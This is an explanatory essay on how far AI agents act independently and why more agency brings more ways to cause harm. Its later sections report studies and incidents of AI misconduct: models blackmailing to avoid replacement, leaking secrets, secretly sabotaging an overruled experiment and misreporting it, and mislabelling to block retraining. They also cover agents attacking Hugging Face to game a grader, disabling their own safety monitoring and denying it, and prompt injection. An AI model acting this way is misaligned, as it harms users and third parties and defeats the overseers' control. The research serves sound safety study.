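The researchers tested models in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It may measure each block as often as it likes, but measurements have a typical error of 10%, so a careful builder takes several and averages them. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimates a height when that is its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as well during the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. Its score would be its actual gain over random towers, 1.5 cm, divided by the 2 cm gain its skill would allow, or 0.75.

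Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did this and three other tasks, such as splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it was asked only for a block's height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they were still well below what its abilities allowed.

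A sceptic might say that the models were only writing the sort of text in which people measure things once. Everitt and colleagues mention the possibility that developers also train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, so a model may be trading off the user's goal against others. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable in each model. But even a perfect score wouldn't establish independence, because a thermostat uses its one sensor and one relay every time and would presumably score close to 1.

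These tests ran in March and April 2025 and excluded the reasoning models of the time, which often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current agents, though the method still applies.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and examined its internal representations. The model navigated mazes with the whole map visible. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference.

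The model also handled a subgoal. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward it. Given two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

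They trained small programs to read the model's internal activity. One reconstructed the maze and got about 70% of the squares right. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, so many of its failures look like attempts to reach the goal with a mistaken picture of the maze. Another program predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in up to 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

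That looks like a rough plan, but the model may not have used it. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at a few positions in the text. They leave open whether the map and the plan cause the moves.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

A study of rhyming verse provides better evidence that a model can use an internal plan. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This is evidence against the possibility that the model improvised the rhyme,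 choosing the last word only when it got there.

They then suppressed those two features and added one for "green". This changed the word at the end of the line, but only when they did so at the line break. Jacopin (2026) reports in *Planning or Improvisation?* that in a wider test on a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word the researchers injected in 70% of cases. However, the researchers had found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan.

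Jacopin tried the same kind of intervention on four much smaller open models. When he injected a word at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the line began with that word in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. He also replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. He interprets this as limiting where the Anthropic result applies, not refuting it, partly because his tools for finding features were cruder.

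Model size seems to explain only partly whether a model plans a rhyme in advance. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break in all three families, and more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that the larger models they studied do little planning when they begin the second line, and activate features for the end of a rhyming line only when they are close to it.

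Models can also prepare for a word over a shorter distance. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, they write "an" instead of "a" because they already represent the word "accountant", and removing that representation changes what they write.

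These experiments show that at least some language models sometimes look beyond the next word, but none shows a model planning an errand in this way. The tax agent writes most of its plan out as text and rereads it at every step, which may make a long internal plan unnecessary.

### When the world changes in mid-task

In two of Everitt and colleagues' tests, things went wrong partway through. In one, the model had to build two towers while 20% of its actions turned into random ones and 20% of the replies to it contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used nearly all the ability they had shown on its separate parts. In the other, the model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a preset height, and the model could then give up or start again. The models most willing to rebuild were mostly those with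 high goal-directedness, although the Gemini models were exceptions.

Both tests resemble opening a window in a heated room. The command for stacking a block works the same way after the collapse as before it, so a model can succeed by persisting with its old method. A test equivalent to reversing the heater would make a lasting change to what a command does. For example, after the tenth move, "stack a on b" might start putting b on a. A model that only persists would keep building the wrong tower, while one that adapts would start swapping the names.

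The useless key is closer to such a test, because removing the door took away the key's purpose. The model mostly adjusted, ignoring the key in 83% of those runs, but the old association still affected some of its moves. The researchers removed the door before each run began, though. A change halfway through would also test whether the model detects that its earlier experience no longer applies.

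### Long tasks and independence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much an agent can do in one go. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs agents on the same tasks, and estimates each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of new models are getting harder to measure. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that horizons in METR's original plot doubled every four months and that the November 2026 update adds tasks that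 take people far longer.

METR says a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, because the hours measure how long a person needs for the task. Agents that succeed are typically several times faster than a person. A thermostat can run unattended for twenty years but couldn't do even the shortest of METR's tasks.

The measure provides good evidence that agents do more than give longer responses. METR excludes work that people could easily split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system. Each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried, so nobody could write out the right sequence of actions at the start.

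A long time horizon is much weaker evidence that an agent can decide what is worth doing. Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its latest update added some that require judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse on these. The models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

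In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon method, METR (2026) pointed out that none of its tasks involved working back and forth with a person. We therefore couldn't tell whether an agent with a three-year horizon could complete a three-year project alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

In the same note, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

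Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they compare different kinds of tasks, but they fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messier work.

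AI agents have been particularly weak at using a computer through its screen. In a January note, METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models perceived screens poorly. An agent with a five-hour horizon on software would then have a horizon of 3 to 7.5 minutes on visual computer use. Models have improved so much since then that the gap may now be quite different. The tax agent avoids most of the problem by reading files and sending mail through tools, but an agent that has to click through old accounting software can't. An agent that misreads a button has failed at perception, which is little evidence about whether it acts independently.

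### One errand under four conditions

On the feedback view, none of this evidence shows a boundary between responding and acting. A model that rebuilds a fallen tower is reducing the difference between the current state and a target, and a longer horizon lets it reduce a larger difference. Someone who holds the adaptation view would want to see the model tested with a command whose effect changes before concluding anything from the tower.

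The own-aims view gives little weight to the length of tasks an agent can complete, since a person chose every task. The model's pursuit of the useless key is more relevant, because the user never asked for it. But for Butlin, it would also matter whether the model learned this behavior from the later effects of its actions or only from text about games. And on Frankfurt's account, an attraction that interferes with everything else the system is doing is more like an addict's craving than an aim of its own.

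The profile view fits the results most easily because they vary so much between abilities. Today's agents are good at long tasks whose results can be checked, weaker at judging what is worth doing, and seldom decide when to start. They therefore do more than respond once a task is under way, but this is only part of what people usually mean by independence.

Researchers could separate the views by giving one agent the tax work under four conditions:

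| What the researchers change | Result that would count | Who would find it decisive |
|---|---|---|
| They move two papers out of the new folder | The agent puts them back | Feedback view |
| They make "send" save a draft, so the sent-mail folder stays empty | The agent finds another way to deliver the papers | Adaptation view |
| They alter the model's internal representation of its reasons for helping | The agent stops when those reasons no longer support the errand | Own-aims view, in the version about reasons |
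| They make no request, and the return is either due tomorrow or already with the tax office | The agent raises the matter only if the return is due | Dias Ferreira, for agency beyond the minimum |

A thermostat passes a version of the first test whenever somebody opens a window, but it would fail the other three. A system that passed the first two tests but failed the fourth would count as an agent on the adaptation view, though Dias Ferreira would say that it still depends on others to know when to act. The third test is the hardest to carry out because researchers would first need a reliable way to change a model's reasons from inside, and Arghal and colleagues had trouble changing even a model's next step in a maze. The biological version of the own-aims view would need a different experiment because it depends on whether the agent's own survival is at stake, which none of these four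 conditions changes.

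## Why more agency brings more ways to cause harm

A thermostat that fails in January can lead to burst pipes or leave an elderly tenant dangerously cold. But it controls only one switch, so an engineer can list nearly everything that could go wrong before anybody buys it. Nobody could write such a list for the tax agent, which might send a bank statement to the wrong firm or follow an instruction that a stranger hid in an invoice.

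Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four traits that produce this difference. They offer no definition of agency, but hold that a system has more of it the more of these traits it has, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is how far the system can accomplish a goal when nobody has specified how.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
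- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if somebody designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or rest on predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks out the relevant papers and reads them. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the finished review. The user no longer has to say which papers matter, and may have no way to do so.

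By these definitions, a thermostat scores high on two of the traits, because nobody approves each switching of the heater and its objective is a number on a dial. But its three-line rule specifies exactly what to do, and it does no planning. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about factory robots, which run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them. They call such robots autonomous but say they lack agency. Problems start when a system both acts directly and works out for itself what to do, because it can then affect the world in ways nobody considered beforehand.

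Chan and colleagues insist that agency in AI systems doesn't move responsibility from people to machines. An employer can be liable for hiring a careless employee, and a company can be held responsible for its software. They use the word "agency" because they think developers don't fully control what these systems do, even when the code has no bugs.

### Acting directly and filling gaps

A chatbot that gets a bank account number wrong does no damage until somebody pays money into the account. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic systems already in use, notes that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. Having a person make the payment is slower, but it adds a check, because the person might notice that the account number has a digit too many.

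If a thermostat turns the heater on by mistake, it usually corrects the error at the next reading, and the worst result is a warm room. An AI agent that handles taxes can take many more kinds of action, and some can't be undone. For example, the separate accounts that Windows gives agents make it possible to trace an email an agent sent, but not to recall it.

The request to "sort my tax documents and send them to my accountant" also leaves out a great deal. It doesn't say to keep the originals where they are, or to exclude the papers of the user's husband, who has a different accountant. A human assistant would fill in most of these gaps from ordinary knowledge of offices and marriages, and the agent usually does too. But it can fill a gap badly without anyone having given it a wrong instruction. The thermostat can't make this kind of mistake because its rule covers every possible temperature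 reading.

Such mistakes can happen in ordinary tasks. In an Australian case from August 2026, a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. ASD (2026) notes that the user hadn't explicitly approved this and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The user presumably didn't think to tell the assistant not to remove other people from the list, since few people would say that to a human assistant.

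Longer instructions help, but each extra line covers only a problem that somebody has already thought of. Nobody could check every situation that can come up on an office computer the way they could check a thermostat across its full range of temperatures.

### Subgoals that nobody gave it

Finding the accountant's address is a harmless subgoal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some potentially harmful subgoals would help a system achieve almost any goal. A system will usually do better with more resources, and it can't continue once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence". It requires only a goal and the ability to predict obstacles to it, not a fear of death or love of money. A thermostat can't predict anything,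 so it can't act to avoid being unplugged.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, turned part of the argument into a theorem. In a simplified version, an agent can either accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Suppose we know nothing about its goal, so we give each of the four outcomes a random value from the same distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice for three goals in four. If staying on gave access to 99 outcomes, it would be right for 99 goals in 100. The agent keeps its options open simply because most of the outcomes it might want require staying on.

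Critics reject the assumption that an agent's goals are drawn at random, arguing that developers train models to complete tasks and stop. An agent that wants only to finish its task has no reason to resist being switched off afterwards. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow accepted the assumption and found that agents with randomly chosen desires would lean toward leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires and having more choices later. Gallow found no similar lean toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the results give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Turner has also cautioned that a theorem about the best possible policies is a poor guide to what training produces.

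An agent also has little use for extra power when it has an easier route to its goal. If the mail server rejects an attachment, compressing the folder takes a few seconds, while obtaining an administrator's password takes much longer and may fail. The argument therefore seems strongest where somebody has blocked the easy routes and the agent keeps trying, as in most of the evidence below.

### Instructions from strangers

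The tax agent's model receives the user's request, the contents of her files and the results of its tools as text. Developers mark which part is which, and they train models to follow the user's instructions and treat the rest only as information. But this is a learned habit, and it can fail. Prompt injection exploits this. For example, an attacker might add a line to an invoice telling the agent to forward the whole folder to another address.

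A person can fool a thermostat by holding a candle under its sensor, but this only lets them influence whether the device turns the heat on or off. Someone who fools an AI tax agent can use all of its tools, possibly from another continent.

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) measured how easily others can get agents to cause harm. They built five small teams of agents with simulated tools, including a travel agency, a software company and a personal assistant that handles calendars and bank payments. They then wrote 238 harmful actions, such as buying something without permission or deleting the user's files. In the main experiment, one agent in the team secretly worked against the others. It couldn't perform the harmful action itself, so it had to persuade another agent to do it while appearing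 to do its normal job.

In the worst case, agents were vulnerable between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were more likely to comply with the attack. Nöther and colleagues found that a malicious fellow agent was much more effective than instructions hidden in a tool's output, so these figures are a poor guide to what one doctored invoice would achieve. They also found that having a model screen the messages between agents was an effective defence.

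This weakness comes from the ability to change course in response to feedback from the environment, which is central to the adaptation view. An agent that ignored everything it read after the user's request would be immune to prompt injection, but it would also keep sending the oversized attachment forever. None of Chan and colleagues' four traits quite covers this weakness.

### Fifty steps without a check

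If each step of an errand has an independent 0.5% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one such error in 50 steps is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. If checks catch nine in ten of these errors before they do damage, the chance falls to 0.05% per step and about 2.5% for the whole errand.

| Steps | Chance of a harmful error, no checks | Chance if checks catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
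| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 63% | 9.5% |

Real steps are not independent. If the agent picks the wrong accountant at step 12, everything it sends afterwards goes to the wrong person. The average number of errors over 50 steps is still 0.25, but if errors cluster, more errands finish without any, and those that go wrong contain more of them. The 0.5% error rate is also only an illustration. No single rate applies to agents, because "steps" include actions as different as opening a folder and emptying it.

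A thermostat that switches 20 times a day takes more than 7,000 steps a year, and its owner checks hardly any of them. But its steps don't build on one another as an agent's do, and an error at noon has usually disappeared by one o'clock, whereas an agent's errors can remain in a folder for months.

*The AI Agent Index* identifies users' trust as another source of risk, since it is likely to grow as agents take on longer and more complex tasks with less oversight. Someone who has watched 30 errands go well may stop reading the agent's emails before they go out, which removes a check just as the errands are getting longer.

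### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model can refuse less often when it runs as an agent. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They made ten harmful requests, three times each, both to the model alone and to the same model inside a program that operates a web browser. The websites were imitations of services such as Gmail and LinkedIn. The model alone refused every time, but as a web agent it completed a third of the harmful tasks.

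The researchers then added the parts of the agent one at a time to see which mattered. One part was the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation.

| Setup | Refused outright | Made a workable harmful plan | Completed the harmful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | – |
| With the request also placed in the system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% | – |
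| And producing its actions one step at a time | 73.3% | 26.7% | – |
| And with a running record of its actions and the pages it saw | 53.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| The same agent on real websites | 10.0% | 30.0% | 3.3% |

Chiang and colleagues suggest several reasons why a web agent may carry out a harmful request. In safety training, harmful requests mostly come from users, so the same words may not trigger a refusal when they appear in the system prompt. When a task is split into small steps, each step can look harmless, such as clicking on a text box. A long record of pages and clicks may also bury the original request or lead the agent to reconsider a refusal. In some runs, the agent said it couldn't help and then helped anyway. Many web agents also have a model reword the user's request before they start, and removing this step raised outright refusals by 13 percentage points.

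One result complicates the idea that more agency always means more danger. Writing out the whole plan before acting reduced refusals by 10 percentage points, while deciding one step at a time reduced them by 20. A model that plans a task through to the end may be more likely to notice that the outcome is harmful. But with 30 runs per setup, the difference amounts to three runs.

The last row of the table shows that on real websites the agent refused far less often, but it hardly ever finished the task because real pages were too complicated for it. Its lack of skill partly prevented harm, and agents have become much more skilled since 2024. The test was small, and newer models may well refuse more, but the result is still good evidence that we can't infer how an agent will behave from how its model behaves in a chat window.

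### Models under pressure in simulated companies

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes what 16 models from several developers did when nobody asked them to cause harm, whereas in Chiang and colleagues' test a person asked for it. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company and could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In one scenario, it learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it. In another, somebody claiming to be from a rival company asked it for confidential blueprints.

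The researchers varied two conditions. The model might or might not face replacement, and its assigned goal, usually to serve American interests, might or might not conflict with the company's new direction. Two models illustrate the pattern, with 100 runs for each figure in the first three rows:

| Situation | Harmful act | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by a model with opposite goals | Blackmail | 96% | 80% |
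| Replacement by a model with the same goals, no assigned goal | Blackmail | 86% | 0% |
| Conflict over goals, no replacement | Leaking blueprints | 57% | 99% |
| Neither | Either | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 behaved much as the subgoal argument predicts. It resisted replacement when its successor would have worked against its goal, and accepted it when the successor would have done the same job better. Claude Opus 4 mostly resisted in both cases. If staying in operation were only a means to doing its work, it should have accepted the better replacement, so something else must have contributed. Anthropic suspects a mixture of a tendency toward self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the emails' claims. The model may also have been reproducing how threatened machines behave in stories.

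These figures are not forecasts, because the researchers revised the scenarios until two Claude models misbehaved often and closed off the ethical alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. When the models had other options, they preferred ethical ones. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use at the time. Some models may also have believed they were being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this before acting, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that models may misbehave more in real use than in tests, although a model's stated conclusion may not be what drives its behaviour.

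A plain instruction not to use people's private affairs as leverage lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The agent treated the instruction as one more consideration to weigh against its goal, whereas a working thermostat with a rule never to heat above 25 °C follows that rule whatever else is happening in the house.

In the newest comparable study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the old blackmail tests. They looked for new failures in models from six developers and found several.

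In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, and the project's leader overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one case, it made the key step do nothing and then reported a normal result. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, but most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and said so. In another scenario, a company's founder gradually tried to draw the agent into hiding a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Some models went too far in resisting him and used his laptop to warn the investors.

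One revealing experiment on agency involved hardly any tools. Claude Mythos Preview had to label whether another model had obeyed its operator, in cases where the other model had refused on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals away, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told that the opposite label would have that effect, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. The transcripts were the same, so the model was choosing its label partly for the result. On the adaptation view, this is close to a textbook sign of agency, since the behaviour changed when its effects did. A single word could affect the world because an automated process was set up to use it.

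Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these numbers. They searched harder for failures in some models than in others, and the labelling cases were ones that Claude models were especially likely to care about. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also mentioned that it might be in a test.

### Agents on real systems

The largest known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies the control of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.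 Both organisations published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Nobody had given them that aim. Each agent had a specific exercise to solve, and its instructions ruled out other methods. But many of the exercises had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents that couldn't pass by honest means adopted the subgoal of fooling the grader, so they tried to find out how it worked. METR concluded that the attack was mainly a search for clues about the grader. The agents believed the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, but it didn't, so they gained nothing from the attack.

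OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, passwords and information as resources for the group. This is the clearest real example so far of a system acquiring resources because they are useful for many ends. There was less support for the other half of the argument, that systems will try to preserve themselves. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their chance of passing, so that the others could learn something. One that expected to fail anyway called its sacrifice "rational". This fits the argument that survival is a subgoal, since an agent that values survival only as a means should give it up once it no longer serves the goal. It doesn't fit the view that machines will try to survive whatever their purpose.

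Agents also took on aims from one another. One agent had paused after reasoning that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another then posted a message telling it to go ahead, and it treated this as permission. The message had the same effect as a prompt injection, although no outsider had written it. Unlike a thermostat, an agent can also refuse. Some read the messages, called the activity unethical and declined to take part.

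An expert quoted by Scimex, an Australian science news service, argued that no single output could have revealed the danger, because it developed through a sequence of actions. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during these exercises. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI's customers use. The account of the agents' motives may contain errors, because there was far too much text for three people to read. The investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to search it, and found that the search agents made mistakes.

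In other incidents, the agent's aims are less clear. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government heard about it only in September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach shows that an agent can act directly on someone else's system without the people affected finding out for months. By itself, it doesn't establish whether the agent wanted the data, was pursuing another goal or had misread the limits of its task.

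On 20 October OpenAI described two cases that bear more closely on the question of subgoals. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, though nobody had asked them to. This looks like the same kind of gap-filling as in the gym-booking case, where the agent removes whatever keeps it from finishing its task. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence. But one of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, which persistence alone doesn't explain, and the company admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

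Lynch and colleagues mention a smaller case with a clearer motive. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. In Anthropic's simulations a year earlier, models had pressured people who stood in their way, but only after researchers had removed their other options. This agent still had other options, such as revising its code or offering it to another project.

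We can't tell from these reports how often agents misbehave, because nobody publishes the number of comparable tasks in which nothing went wrong. Dividing the 700 attackers in July by the tens of thousands of agents wouldn't give a meaningful rate either, because the agents influenced one another, many had impossible tasks, and most never saw the messages. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. The investigators had agreed not to examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The number of reported incidents also depends on who looks and who discloses, so a company that publishes many may be watching its agents more closely.

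### The Boeing 737 MAX

Simple controllers can also be dangerous, which suggests that agency is not the main source of danger. The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight software not much more sophisticated than a thermostat. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the tail surface to push the nose down. It had no world model, made no plans and responded only to its inputs. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

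In both crashes, MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, the sensor still gave a high reading, and MCAS pushed again. A thermostat with a sensor stuck at 15 °C follows almost the same logic and keeps heating the room. The MCAS failure was deadly because the software controlled the tail of an airliner close to the ground. How bad a failure can get depends mostly on what the system controls, so someone who wants to prevent deaths should consider that before asking how much agency the system has.

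This doesn't refute the claim that agency brings more ways to cause harm, because MCAS had essentially one. It could move the tail when it shouldn't, or fail to move it when it should. Engineers could ask about that in advance, and the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and respond within seconds, and it left MCAS out of their manuals. These were errors about a hazard that was easy to describe, and the repair was easy to describe too. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the reading goes high, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull.

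More agency might even have helped, because a system that could investigate why its two sensors disagreed, or detect that its own corrections were making matters worse, might have stopped. An agent could therefore be safer than a simple controller in the situations its designers worry about most. But it would also bring new hazards, and these can seldom be fixed as neatly as MCAS was. A gym could forbid agents to touch its waiting list, for example, but that rule would not protect another business with a different kind of list.

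People can foresee some of the harms agents might cause. Omohundro predicted in 2008 that goal-seeking systems would try to acquire resources, and researchers had long known that programs cheat on tests. But by June 2026 nobody seems to have foreseen that hundreds of agents stuck on exam questions would attack another company to find out how they were being marked.

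## Whether AI can be as useful with less agency

A person who asks an agent to send tax documents to her accountant wants them to arrive and doesn't particularly care whether the agent can decide how to send them. If a less agentic system did the job as well, she would avoid some of the risk without losing anything. Holden Karnofsky, Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each argued that people could get most of what they want from AI without building general-purpose agents. The pseudonymous writer Gwern expects agents to displace less agentic systems because agents earn more and learn better. Microsoft still uses agents but limits what they can access.

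### Advice without action

In 2012 Karnofsky was a head of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he complained that a charity concerned with dangerous AI had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky described the two kinds of program like this:

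- a tool calculates which action would score best on some measure, then summarises the calculation for a person;
- an agent calculates which action would score best on the same measure, then carries it out.

Programmers can leave out a program's actions if they can separate them from its calculations. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible for nearly all existing software and probably for much more intelligent software. He also saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive anyone, since its instructions don't include bringing about a result.

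A developer could separate the tax agent in this way by making the harness display the model's tool calls instead of running them. But the model would then get stuck early, because it learned of the second accountant only by searching the contacts. Karnofsky anticipated part of this problem and allowed a tool a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data. An adviser that can read but not change anything might keep much of the benefit, since language models using tools in a loop seem to gain mostly from what they read. Even reading carries some risk, because a doctored page could get the adviser to open a web address containing the user's data.

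Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each built for a bounded task. For household bills, one service might read the invoices, another compare them with last year's, and another draft the payments. Each would stop once it had produced its output. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, summarises Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler didn't dismiss the dangers of agents. He called their importance "assumed, not debated" in a post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*. His proposal is weakest where the services are connected, because a program that keeps calling them until the bills are paid, like the tax agent's loop, could combine services that are not agents into one.

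Advice can also be dangerous when people follow it. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool asked for the best plan will take into account all its owner's resources, including the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. According to Gwern, Armstrong also worried that a tool's summary might leave out a drawback people would care about. People can quickly check simple advice, such as a driving route, but few could check a plan that includes ten thousand lines of code.

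### Prediction without goals

Karnofsky's tool still searches for the best action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Given a question and a possible answer, it returns a probability, such as a 4% chance that an invoice is fake.

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the affordances to answering questions, and tries to remove the goals.

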